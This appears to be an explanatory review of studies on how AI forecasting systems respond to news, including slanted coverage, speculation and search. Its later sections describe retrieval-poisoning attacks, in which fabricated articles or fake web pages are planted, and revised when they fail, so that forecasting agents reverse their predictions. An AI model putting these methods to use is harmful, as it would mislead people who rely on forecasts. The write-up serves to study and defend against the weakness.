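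influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (dissenter's estimate − average of the other sources)

If the others say 82% and the dissenter says 49%, an influence of 0.67 gives an estimate of about 60%.

In some versions the dissenter's statistics were impossible. For example, a survey of 2,400 customers reported 75% with a 95% confidence interval 0.06 points wide, when the real interval would be about 3.5 points wide. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 identified the flaw every time when they were shown this claim alone and told to review it. In the conversation, Opus questioned the figure in its written reasoning only 15% of the time, and in about two-thirds of those cases it endorsed the source anyway. Jargon from an unrelated field had little influence, so the models did not trust everything that sounded technical.

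Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist naming the exact statistical flaws to look for.

| Model | Influence of impossible statistics: before → after checklist | Influence of valid statistics: before → after checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |

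The paper describes the result as blanket scepticism, because every model that lost trust in the invalid statistics also lost some trust in the valid ones. That description seems too harsh for GPT-5.4, whose trust in valid statistics barely fell. But a real forecaster would not know in advance which flaw to look for, and a milder instruction to check that the numbers were consistent worked less well.

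Search agents have a similar weakness. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested them on an invented internet in which 43% of sites had low credibility. The agents failed because they did not search further or compare conflicting accounts, although the information they needed was available.

### What the model learned in training

A document may also contradict what a model learned in training. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues that neither the document nor the model's memory should automatically prevail. The estimated probability that the document is right should start with how often documents are right in that setting, then be adjusted for evidence about the particular conflict. The size of the disagreement can't show which one is wrong. A model's memory is more reliable for well-known subjects than for obscure ones.

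Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models used outside claims best on the kinds of questions they already answered well. This is discouraging for forecasting, where a model most needs outside information about events too recent to be in its training data. Training data showing that a small airline was solvent two years ago, for example, is weak evidence against a new report that it is in financial trouble.

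### A forecaster with one article removed or added

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested how single articles affect Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B with further training in forecasting. It has only 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so larger models may behave differently. For each open-ended question, such as which court would hold a hearing, the model read a few news articles, wrote out its reasoning, and gave an answer with a probability that it was correct.

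Sarfati and colleagues first removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons across 354 questions. The stated probability moved by more than 5 points in 460 of those comparisons. In 107 of the 460 (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the original prompt, so a reader would have had little chance of noticing from the reasoning that the missing article had mattered.

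The true share could be higher or lower. Sarfati and colleagues compared the reasoning by its words and characters, so they could have missed a small but important change in meaning. They also averaged only three forecasts per prompt. If single forecasts varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, two such averages would differ by more than 5 points about half the time, even with no article removed. Some of the 460 changes may therefore be due to chance, in which case there was no influence to disclose.

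For the opposite test, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions.

| Result | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The forecast followed the article and the reasoning cited it | 81.2% |
| The reasoning mentioned the article but the forecast resisted it | 14.7% |
| The forecast followed the article and the reasoning never mentioned it | 2.5% |

The open citations would help a human reviewer find the article, but the reviewer would still have to work out that it was false. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model treats any plausible article as strong evidence, regardless of quality. Their experiment can't fully support this, because they added no true or neutral articles for comparison. For example, a forecaster that followed 81% of false articles but 99% of true ones would have some ability to tell them apart.

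The format of the questions may have made the model easier to mislead. It was right 86–94% of the time when the articles contained the correct answer and only 26–33% when they did not, so it seems to choose mainly from the answers in the articles. A false article that names a court gives it another answer to choose from. A yes-or-no question about the airline already contains both possible answers, so an article has less to add.

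Written reasoning may also come too late to correct the error. When Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the main test questions, with almost the same confidence. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 points. Removing documents and checking whether the answer changes is a better way to find which one influenced a model than asking it. In Naphade's experiments, Llama correctly named the most influential document on only 26% of questions.

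### What internal probes add

Sarfati and colleagues also tried to read the forecaster's confidence from its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers while the model itself stays unchanged. Theirs estimated whether the final answer would prove correct:

1. They recorded the activations at one layer of the model for all N tokens (words or parts of words) in a stretch of text, as a matrix X with one row per token.
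2. They compressed X into a small table, (XL)ᵀ(XR)/N, where L and R are matrices learned in training. The table captures which patterns of activation tend to occur together.
3. A weighted sum of the table's entries gave the estimate.

The probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the probabilities the model stated. It was no better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, so its advantage was in matching probabilities to results. On questions from another news source, Al Jazeera, its calibration error rose to 0.140, still below the model's 0.178.

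When researchers added or removed articles, a similar probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the model's forecast in 84% of cases, and in 78.5% of the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, but it can't tell a false article from a true one. It also isn't needed to show that an article mattered, because comparing the model's stated forecasts with and without the article already does that. The probe is more useful as a source of better-calibrated probabilities, but the experiments don't show whether they stay better calibrated when an article is false. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models rarely give outsiders.

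### Do models react too little or too much?

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that models react too little to news. They took 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, each with at least 100 human forecasts, and treated new comments as a sign that something had happened. For each comment, they searched the preceding week for the closest news article, which gave them 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. Six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters forecast each question as of the day it opened, then again with the article's title and headline. Yuan and colleagues compared the change with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period.

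The models' stated forecasts matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no real change) only 22–35% of the time, while random guessing would score 33%. A model's change typically differed from the crowd's by about 15 or 16 points. Adding the news also moved the models further from the crowd on average. When asked only for the direction, the best model was right 49% of the time, so the headlines did contain usable information. The two larger reasoning models did worse when given every headline since the question opened, and they more often changed their forecasts when the crowd's had stayed about the same.

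Yuan and colleagues call the models conservative, but they do not report the average size of the models' changes, and a 15-point gap could come from moving too little, too far or the wrong way. Several features of the design also make the sizes hard to compare:

- The crowd's change reflected all the news since the question opened, while in the main test the model saw one headline. Even a perfect response to that headline could look too small.
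- The models gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10, so they could not state a change of less than 10 points.
- A formula converted the crowd's probabilities to a scale that stops at 0.73. A crowd that moved from 50% to 90% counted as moving only 20 points, which would make a model that moved the full 40 look excitable.

The evidence better supports calling models erratic than calling them too cautious. They may still react too little to ordinary news and too much to planted articles. The Metaculus headlines often bore only indirectly on the question, and 2 of the 20 pairs that Yuan and colleagues checked by hand failed their relevance test. Claude, however, wrote its misleading articles for the exact question. A model that responds more to relevance than to reliability would overlook a headline about an airline's lender hiring insolvency lawyers, but be swayed by an invented article announcing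 the date of the airline's bankruptcy filing.

Making a forecaster more or less responsive to all news would not fix this. Suppose it treats every article as having a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves a 5% forecast to 14%. The newsletter's story justifies a forecast of 29%, while a planted article that would have appeared whatever the truth justifies no change. A larger ratio would reduce the error on the newsletter's story but increase it on the planted article.

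## What slanted, speculative and irrelevant news does to calibration

Even accurate articles can mislead a forecaster by favouring one outcome, and honest speculation can be mistaken for evidence. Researchers have measured these effects by giving models the same questions with and without news.

### English-language coverage of the war in Ukraine

The most detailed test of slanted coverage concerns the war in Ukraine. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) collected about 93,000 predictions from four models on 111 Polymarket prediction markets. Sixty-five of the markets asked whether one side would control a particular place by a given date, and the other 46 concerned diplomacy, such as negotiations and sanctions. The researchers varied the information the models received and had them predict each market's price up to seven days ahead.

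The table shows the models' errors on the territorial markets at seven days, compared with assuming that the price would not change. A negative number means the model's error was smaller.

| Information given | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market description and price data | −5.3% | +3.5% | +12.9% |
| The same, plus a price chart | −4.9% | +2.3% | +5.6% |
| Description, price data and English news | −1.6% | +5.9% | +16.9% |
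| All English material (chart, news, war map, traders' comments) | +1.0% | +15.5% | +19.4% |
| All English material plus Ukrainian military sources | −1.8% | +12.3% | +15.5% |

The full set of English material also moved forecasts towards Russian capture of territory, by 2.4 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.4 for GPT-5-mini and 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (p = 0.066, so possibly chance). Shifts in that direction were wrong 64–72% of the time. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, served as a control because its training data extended past the events and included their outcomes. Its shifts towards capture were still wrong 72% of the time. Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the text rather than from the models' lack of information about the outcomes.

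The 64–72% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers compared it with 50%. Only 3 of the 65 territorial markets resolved yes, so most prices had to fall towards zero eventually. Even random upward moves would probably have been wrong more than half the time, which could also explain why the model with access to the outcomes did no better.

The average shift towards capture is more convincing, since it comes from comparing the same model with and without the English material. But the news may not have caused all of it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding news alone raised the error by about 2 percentage points, while adding the full set raised it by 12. The increases in error were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Systematic bias accounted for only 2–9% of the models' squared error, and the rest was variance.

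The market price is also an imperfect reference, because it overestimated the chance of Russian capture by 3.5 points compared with what happened. Model forecasts made with English material averaged 3.4 points above the market, so they were probably even further above the truth.

The Ukrainian sources were daily loss reports from the General Staff, a defence news site and 16 Telegram channels run by soldiers, journalists and analysts. They moved forecasts back by 0.1 to 0.3 points, which reversed more than half of the shift for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 4% of it for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Errors fell for all three models, though not significantly (p = 0.10–0.37).

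All of these sources take Ukraine's side, so the experiment partly offset one slant with another. This works only if the two slants are opposite, and the forecaster has no way to know when they balance. The added sources must also be relevant to the question. On the diplomatic markets, the same military sources raised the errors of both Gemini 2.5 models by about 6%.

Models may also forecast worse when they cite a respected source. The models cited the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, in about half of their written reasoning. They predicted the direction of the price correctly 51% of the time when they cited it and 62% when they did not. Khandoga and colleagues caution that the models may have cited it more often on harder questions. A forecaster still could not safely ignore the institute, because Polymarket uses its maps to help decide how these markets resolve.

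### Recent headlines, rumours and the wrong subject

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested a wider range of topics. They gave 150 questions from prediction platforms to four models that are now old (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), first without news and then with up to ten news snippets published before each question was created.

| Subject (25 questions each) | Average accuracy of the four models: without → with news | GPT-5's Brier score: without → with news |
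|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% → 59% | 0.26 → 0.23 |
| Sports | 52% → 59% | 0.28 → 0.23 |
| Politics | 67% → 68% | 0.21 → 0.18 |
| Geopolitics | 85% → 80% | 0.14 → 0.13 |
| Technology | 68% → 58% | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| Entertainment | 63% → 49% | 0.24 → 0.27 |

Across all subjects, average accuracy fell from 64% to 62%. GPT-5's Brier score improved in five of six subjects, but its expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.19 without news and 0.20 with it. With 25 questions per subject, one question changes a model's accuracy by 4 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

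The table leaves out the other models' Brier scores because at least one set is not credible. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If its probabilities had matched its yes-or-no answers, the score would have been at most 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The model probably sometimes gave its confidence in a "no", which the scoring treated as the probability of a "yes".

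Karkar and Chopra describe three ways news turned correct answers into wrong ones. The first is recency bias. Without news, a model gave a 34% chance that the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Its rationale was that the index was near resistance at 6,000 and had few trading days left. When given news of record highs and of strategists raising their targets, the model gave 54%, but the index was not above 6,050 on that date. This example is debatable, because news that an index is close to a threshold should raise the forecast somewhat, and one outcome can't show that 54% was too high.

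The example of anchoring on rumours is stronger. One question asked whether tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model answered no with 85% confidence. After reading headlines that tariffs were "likely" to rise to 150%, it answered yes with 65% confidence. Raising the probability of yes from 15% to 65% implies a likelihood ratio of 10.5, higher than the 7.7 for the newsletter's report that the airline would fail. Yet the headlines described only a possibility, and a rise to exactly 150% would not have counted.

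News can also change how a model interprets a question, which Karkar and Chopra call definition drift. One question asked whether applications for MATS, a recurring academic programme, would open in March. A model gave 58% without news, but 35% after reading search results that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials and opens registration months earlier. The programme's applications did open in March. A relevance filter that compared the articles with a written description of the programme might have helped, but comparing them with the word "MATS" would not have.

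### When coverage of a possibility looks like evidence

News can also raise forecasts overall. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) mainly studies planted articles, but it first tests its forecasters on ordinary news. This test used 500 resolved questions, 15% of which resolved yes, and a collection of 17.4 million articles. The forecasters used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B.

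| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Average forecast | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen without news | 0.159 | 0.183 | 0.33 | 0.707 |
| Qwen with news | 0.250 | 0.343 | 0.49 | 0.722 |
| Qwen with news, stricter filter and base-rate prompt | 0.184 | 0.242 | 0.39 | 0.744 |
| Hermes without news | 0.192 | 0.270 | 0.42 | 0.719 |
| Hermes with news | 0.226 | 0.325 | 0.48 | 0.750 |
| Always answering 15% | 0.127 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.500 |

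The ranking score is the probability that a model gave a higher forecast to an event that happened than to one that did not. News improved it slightly, so the articles contained useful information. But news raised Qwen's average forecast from 33% to 49%, although only 15% of the events happened. Both models scored worse than a forecaster that always answered 15%, and market prices scored 0.074.

This general rise accounts for about nine-tenths of the worsening in Qwen's Brier score. A Brier score equals the squared gap between the average forecast and the base rate, plus the variance of the individual errors. The squared gap rose from (0.33 − 0.15)² = 0.032 without news to (0.49 − 0.15)² = 0.116 with it.

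The AIA Forecaster's statistical correction would not fix optimism caused by news, because it would leave a forecast of 50% unchanged and raise a forecast of 60%, even when both were already too high. Correcting for this optimism requires lowering all the forecasts by an amount estimated from past questions.

Forecasts also rose with the number of retrieved articles, averaging 20% on questions with none and 46% on questions with three to five. Part of this difference could be justified, because events that nobody writes about may be less likely to happen. The comparison of Qwen with and without news avoids this problem because it uses the same questions in both conditions.

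The likelihood ratio explains why coverage of a possibility is weak evidence that it will happen. Suppose journalists speculate about collapse at 90% of the struggling airlines that later fail and at 60% of those that survive. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so the coverage should raise a 5% forecast to about 7%. If the same wave of interest produced five such articles, the forecast should still be about 7%. A model that counted each article as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times and reach 29%, the same forecast that the newsletter's specific report justified.

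Even 7% may be too high, because people tend to write forecasting questions about airlines that are already in the news. If the 5% base rate comes from questions like these, it already reflects the coverage, so the right likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 5%.

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 216 prediction-market questions, with and without access to old Reddit posts. Many of the entertainment questions asked whether a particular song would be number one on the Billboard chart that week, and the answer was nearly always no. Without the posts, the models stayed near that base rate and were usually right. With them, the models treated fans' excitement as evidence for yes. Across eight of the models, searching made correct entertainment forecasts wrong 31 more times than it made wrong ones correct.

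To counter this error, the prompt in the third row of Lu and Zhang's table included an instruction to weigh base rates heavily and a warning that news about a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. The system also used a stricter relevance filter and kept at most five articles, so the experiment doesn't isolate the prompt's effect. Together, these changes undid most of the rise in Qwen's average forecast, but it still scored worse than it had with no news. The warning is too absolute, since speculation is sometimes slightly more common before real events.

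Genuine reports of specific events also misled the models. Lu and Zhang mention a reported apology letter from Ukraine's President Zelensky to Donald Trump and a media deal between ESPN and the NFL. In both cases, the coverage made the wrong outcome seem likely, and the forecast was badly wrong.

### What search adds to stronger systems

Small models' difficulties with news don't mean that forecasters should stop reading it. For the AIA Forecaster, Alur and colleagues compared no search with two search services, which they call A and B. They tested each service with three queries written in advance (simple) and with the model directing its own search (agentic).

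| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1230 |
| Service B, simple | 0.1217 |
| Service B, agentic | 0.1182 |
| Service A, simple | 0.1174 |
| Service A, agentic | 0.1140 |

The weakest search added almost nothing, which may explain why some earlier studies found that search did not help. Another reason is that many of those systems could see prediction-market prices, which already reflect much of the news. On questions from prediction markets, agentic search improved the AIA system's score from 0.116 to 0.085 when it could not see the price. Giving it the price without search improved the score to 0.103, about 42% of the gain from search.

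The benefit was much larger in a live test in August 2025. On 64 markets, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. The score without search was far worse than the score from answering 50% every time. All the markets closed within 11 days of the start of the test, so recent news may have been unusually valuable. The sample is also small.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, at five points in the life of 150 prediction markets on Kalshi. Search improved every model's overall score, but it made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. It helped all ten models on economic statistics and sports, and hurt seven of them on politics. GPT-5.2's Brier score on politics was almost the same as the market's without search, but 48% worse with it. Each subject had only 30 markets, and the paper gives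 no margins of error. The largest gains from search came just before markets closed, when leaked information about the outcome could have inflated them.

*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) prevented such leaks by saving search results while the questions were still open, starting on 14 September 2026. Four models from different developers later received the saved results. On 144 questions, the models' Brier scores ranged from 0.258 to 0.300 without the results and from 0.217 to 0.244 with them. Every model improved, though only two did so significantly, and all still did worse than market prices, which scored 0.176.

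To find out why the models trailed the market, Tao and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts. If forecasts are grouped by stated probability and b is the base rate, then:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b)

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Resolution is the average squared gap between the observed frequency in each group of forecasts and b, so it is high when a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. The average of the four models' forecasts was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution. These models mostly lacked the information to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones and, unlike Lu and Zhang's, had no general calibration problem to correct.

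Individual models could still be badly calibrated. Events to which Claude Sonnet 5 gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time. In one case, it mistook undated pages about a 2018 win for news of an upcoming match. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of AI agents on tasks other than forecasting, found that web search made agents more overconfident, while running code made them less so.

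The models in ForecastGym slightly beat the market when the news pointed towards the eventual outcome. They did worse overall only because of questions where the news was mixed or misleading. This pattern is partly built into the classification, because the model that classified the news knew the outcomes, and anyone who follows the news will do well when it turns out to be right. The comparison with the market is still informative, since traders faced the same misleading coverage but were less affected, either because they read it better or because they knew something else.

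### When more news helps

Traders seem to have beaten the models mainly by having information the models lacked. Tao and colleagues examined 111 forecasts on which the models did much worse than the market. The model that classified the causes attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. For one album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of 46,000 or less. The market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. Sales-tracking data could have corrected the error, but more articles repeating the projections would only have reinforced it.

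Models also misread relevant news. One question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. Every model read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so only a nearly perfect week would be enough. Three models still gave forecasts between 43% and 60%, while the market was at 6%. Those models already had the decisive fact and needed to do the arithmetic.

Extra articles soon stop helping. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports large gains from the first few article excerpts, levelling off at around five. Halawi and colleagues found that their system approached the human crowd's accuracy when it had at least five relevant articles, although well-covered questions may be easier. In Lee and colleagues' test, Claude did best when it made four to seven searches and worse when it made 13 or more. That doesn't prove the extra searches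 hurt, because Claude may have searched longer on hard questions.

It may be better to decide what information is needed before searching. The system in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) first builds a simple quantitative model of the question, then searches for the numbers the model requires. On 37 events, this took an average of 11.7 searches and gave a Brier score of 0.0802. Searching first and building the model afterwards took 23.9 searches and scored 0.0882. The sample is too small to be sure that the first method is more accurate, but it took about half as many searches. For the airline, the system would look up the cash balance, the loan's due date and the lender's options before reading any commentary.

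The choice of search service can matter as much as the choice of model. In ForecastGym, switching services changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four models differed by 0.027 when they used the same service. Any two services returned mostly different pages, so a second service may find a fact the first missed.

The effect of news also depends on the subject. News helped with sports and with finance or economic statistics in the studies by Karkar and Chopra and by Lee and colleagues. Ye and colleagues also found gains in sports and trading, but their test favoured search because it included only questions for which an automated check, given the outcomes, had found strong support for the right answer in the Reddit archive. Sports, finance and economics have frequent, checkable results, so an article about them is more likely to contain a relevant fact. News hurt forecasts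 on entertainment in both studies that tested it separately, and the results for politics were mixed.

Builders of a forecasting system can test this on the system's own questions by recording one forecast before it searches and another afterwards. If the second forecasts are consistently too high in one subject, the builders can correct them there without making the system less responsive to news on other subjects.

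## What fabricated articles do to AI forecasts

A fabricated article can describe an invented event that bears directly on the forecast question, so a system that responds well to specific, relevant news will probably respond to the fabrication too.

In an early test with only five questions, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025, *FutureX*) published fake web pages that supported unlikely answers, such as that the driver Guanyu Zhou would win the 2026 Formula 1 title. They put the questions to four commercial "deep research" agents, which search the web at length before answering. The pages misled the agents from OpenAI, DouBao and Qwen in all five cases, although those agents also read other sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not cite or use the pages, possibly because Google has its own data on which websites are credible.

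The test conditions favoured the fake pages. Each question included a link to the page, because a search was unlikely to find such a new site, and described the page as breaking news. When a page did not sway an agent, the researchers revised it and tried again.

The test also had no true or neutral pages for comparison. Sarfati and colleagues' experiment, which gave a small forecasting model misleading articles, has the same limitation. Two studies from autumn 2026 added the missing comparisons.

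### Small models and 500 questions

Lu and Zhang used the same 500 resolved questions and small open models as in their test of ordinary news. They had a language model write articles supporting a chosen answer and added them to a private copy of the news archive. The forecasters then searched, filtered and summarised as usual.

The main measure is the reversal rate, the share of forecasts opposing an article's direction that move to its side after the article is added. For the Qwen system with the looser filter, one article arguing for yes reversed 56% of opposing forecasts and raised the average forecast by 13 percentage points. Five articles reversed 74%, and ten reversed 89%. When five articles argued against each system's original forecast, they reversed 69% of this system's forecasts and 73% of those from the system with the stricter filter and base-rate prompt.

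Some of these forecasts would have changed anyway. When Lu and Zhang compared two identical runs with nothing added, 12% of forecasts crossed 50%. They also tested placebo articles, which were neutral articles on the topic, to separate the effect of a claim from the effect of more text. Five placebo articles moved 30% of the looser system's forecasts from below 50% to above it, so the false claims in the five articles for yes account for about 44 points of the 74% reversal rate. Lu and Zhang didn't test a single placebo article, so the claim in one article probably accounts for somewhere between 26 and 44 points of the 56%.

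The placebo articles may not have been neutral enough. One question asked whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025. The sample placebo article for that question reported made-up subpoenas and a made-up reserve shortfall of nearly $1 billion. If other placebo articles also contained evidence for one side, subtracting their effect makes the fabricated articles look less influential than they were.

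In the stricter system, five fabricated articles against the original forecast raised the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.372, far worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score. Placebo articles alone raised it to 0.227, so extra text accounts for less than a quarter of the increase.

The damage depended on which answer the false articles supported. Five articles arguing for yes on every question raised the stricter system's Brier score to 0.432, while five arguing for no slightly improved it, to 0.177. The system's forecasts were already too high, and 85% of the questions resolved no, so the articles arguing for no partly offset this bias.

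The stricter system was more accurate on ordinary news but easier to mislead. After subtracting the placebo's effect, five fabricated articles supporting yes moved its forecasts by 22 points, compared with 18 for the looser system. The model that rated relevance gave fabricated articles an average score of 5.8 out of 6 and genuine ones 3.4, so raising the relevance threshold mostly removed genuine news. About 3.7 of the 5 articles the stricter system kept were fabricated, compared with 4.1 of 10 for the looser system.

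The stricter system's prompt did include instructions to be sceptical of speculation and single-source reports, and to move far from the base rate only for "concrete, confirmed developments". These instructions can't stop fabricated articles, because a fabricated article can easily describe a concrete development and quote someone confirming it, and five articles don't look like a single source.

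On the Tether question, five fabricated articles moved the looser system's forecast from 15% to 95%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 108. One article written for this question reported that the company had filed for bankruptcy. A 95% forecast would have been reasonable if that were true, so the model's mistake was trusting the reports. Let f again be the probability that the reports would appear whatever the truth. The likelihood ratio can be at most 1/f, so a ratio of 108 requires f to be below 1% for the five articles together.

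Changing the publisher's name made almost no difference. The same five articles moved forecasts by 21.5 points when labelled as coming from major news agencies, 21.2 when labelled as coming from obscure websites, and 21.4 under the names of the outlets most common in the archive. Lu and Zhang conclude that the forecaster ignores where articles come from, but the labels may never have reached it. The system reduced each article to bullet points before forecasting, and none of the published prompts included an instruction to keep the publisher's name. The weakness could therefore lie in the summaries, the forecasting model or both. Keeping the names in the summaries might not help much, because Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models barely distinguished between reliable and unreliable outlets even when given the names.

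### Stronger models with the article in front of them

Lu and Zhang's results depend on both whether a system finds a fabricated article and whether the model treats it as true. Zhang and Stadie measured these separately, using more capable models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. They wrote 183 questions about share returns, mostly over one or five days, and took 308 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and a forecasting benchmark, covering sports, politics and economic releases.

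The study measured belief by placing one fabricated article at the top of the five passages the model read. For comparison, it placed a genuine article in the same position for a smaller set of questions.

| Result | Stock questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed forecasts that the fabricated article reversed | 82% | 74% |
| Opposed forecasts that reversed without the article | 17% | 5% |
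| All decisions that changed with the fabricated article | 64% | 52% |
| All decisions that changed with a genuine article | 22% | 17% |

For stock questions, a "decision" was up, down, or a move too small to act on. For market questions, it was whether the forecast was above or below 50%. The last two rows give the fair comparison between fabricated and genuine articles, because genuine articles had no assigned direction that a forecast could go against. In those rows, fabricated articles changed about three times as many decisions as genuine ones.

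The reversal rate was 88% for politics, 83% for economic releases and 51% for sports. Sports may be lower because a single piece of news, such as an injury, leaves the outcome more uncertain than a leaked government decision does. Rates were similar across models on the market questions, at 73% to 77%, but on stocks they ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20.

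Fabricated news also had less influence on longer-term forecasts. Zhang and Stadie tested 37 shares from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. With a single search, the article reversed 72% of the 7-day forecasts it contradicted but 54% of the 30-day ones. For the rebuilt Grok system, the rate fell from 95% to 39%, although the plausible range for the second figure is 17% to 61%. Similarly, Lu and Zhang found that five articles reversed 72% of forecasts on Polymarket questions but 53% on Metaculus questions, which tend to have longer horizons and more detailed resolution rules. A weaker effect over longer horizons makes sense, because other events have more time to outweigh the reported one.

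The 82% for stocks is less dramatic than it sounds, partly because many of the original forecasts were close to zero and a small change could reverse them. The median change was one percentage point of return. The models also had little accuracy to lose, since without the fabricated article they predicted the direction of the share price correctly 48% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. A better test used 83 questions on which the original forecast opposed the article and was large enough to act on. A single article still reversed the forecast on 76% of these questions.

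The reversal rate on market questions has a similar weakness, since a move from 45% to 55% counts the same as one from 10% to 90%. Zhang and Stadie did not report Brier scores, so the effect on these models' calibration is unknown. The AIA Forecaster's final correction never moves a forecast across 50%, so the reversal rate also does not capture any amplification by that correction.

The comparison with genuine articles also doesn't show that the models are swayed more by false reports than by equally important true ones. Zhang and Stadie wanted each genuine article to be new to the system, so they chose ones that its search had not returned, which were probably less relevant than the ones it did return. They had the fabricated articles written for the exact question, and for stocks they kept only those that had moved another model's forecast in the intended direction. Even a perfect reader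 would respond more to a specific report of a huge fine than to routine company news. The experiment does rule out the idea that any new document would have had the same effect. To compare false and true reports fairly, it would have needed genuine articles about equally important events.

### How often the systems found the article

A fabricated article can't affect a forecast if the system never reads it. Exposure is the share of runs in which a given article appears in the text the model forecasts from. Zhang and Stadie measured exposure by adding the article to an archive and letting each system run its own searches. The systems included their rebuilt versions of AIA Forecaster and Grok, which are designed to run many separate searches.

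| Subject | Single search: found → reversed | AIA design: found → reversed | Grok design: found → reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% → 33% | 88% → 33% | 90% → 41% |
| Sports | 23% → 16% | 88% → 22% | 85% → 26% |
| Politics | 33% → 31% | 98% → 63% | 97% → 74% |
| Economic releases | 28% → 30% | 89% → 46% | 83% → 57% |

The first number in each pair is exposure, and the second is the share of opposed forecasts that reversed across all runs, including runs that missed the article.

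A system can find the article about nine times in ten without an unusually good search tool, because the table counts a run as exposed if any of the AIA design's ten agents, or any of the Grok design's eight separate forecasts, found it. If each of ten agents independently had the single-search system's 17% chance of finding the article, at least one would find it 84% of the time. More searching helps a forecaster find an important court filing for the same reason.

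High exposure therefore does not mean that most of the agents read the article. This may explain why the AIA design reversed 33% of opposed stock forecasts when it searched for itself, but 54% when Zhang and Stadie put the article in every agent's first set of results. On stocks, the AIA design did no worse overall than the single search, although most of the single search's reversals were noise. On politics, however, the AIA design's reversal rate was 63% whether it searched or was given the article.

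Reading more news gave some protection. When given a fabricated article, the single-search system, which read five passages including the article, changed 60% of its decisions. A single AIA agent, which read about 22, changed 39%. Averaging the ten agents lowered the figure only to 34%, as one would expect if the same article misled several of them. The choice of model could matter more than the design. On stock questions, both designs reversed more than 90% of the forecasts that the article opposed when they ran on Grok 4.20, but 54% to 60% when they ran on three other models.

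The exposure figures may not carry over to the live web. Each archive held only 2,867 to 4,521 passages, so a fabricated article had little competition. The rebuilt systems lacked the originals' web search, and the rebuilt Grok system could not search X. The test also omitted the AIA Forecaster's selection of outlets, which might have excluded the article.

Lu and Zhang's result suggests that archive size isn't the whole explanation. Their 17.4 million articles covered 16 months, so a typical 60-day search window would have held about two million, yet the search still returned 84% of the fabricated articles. But their system ranked articles by similarity to the question, while a commercial search engine may also use a site's age and reputation. Zeng and colleagues supplied links because they expected searches to miss their new site. No study has measured how often a live forecasting system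 finds a fabricated article on the open web, since that would require publishing false news.

### Whether the models could tell

Of the written explanations for the single-search forecasts, 95% gave the invented event as a reason and only 6% questioned whether it had happened, according to a language model that graded them. The stock prompt already included a warning that the evidence might be unreliable and an instruction to "weigh it critically".

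Zhang and Stadie then showed models one passage at a time, gave them the date, and asked whether the passage was fabricated.

| Model | Fabricated articles it called fabricated | Genuine passages it called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| All four | 98% | 46% |

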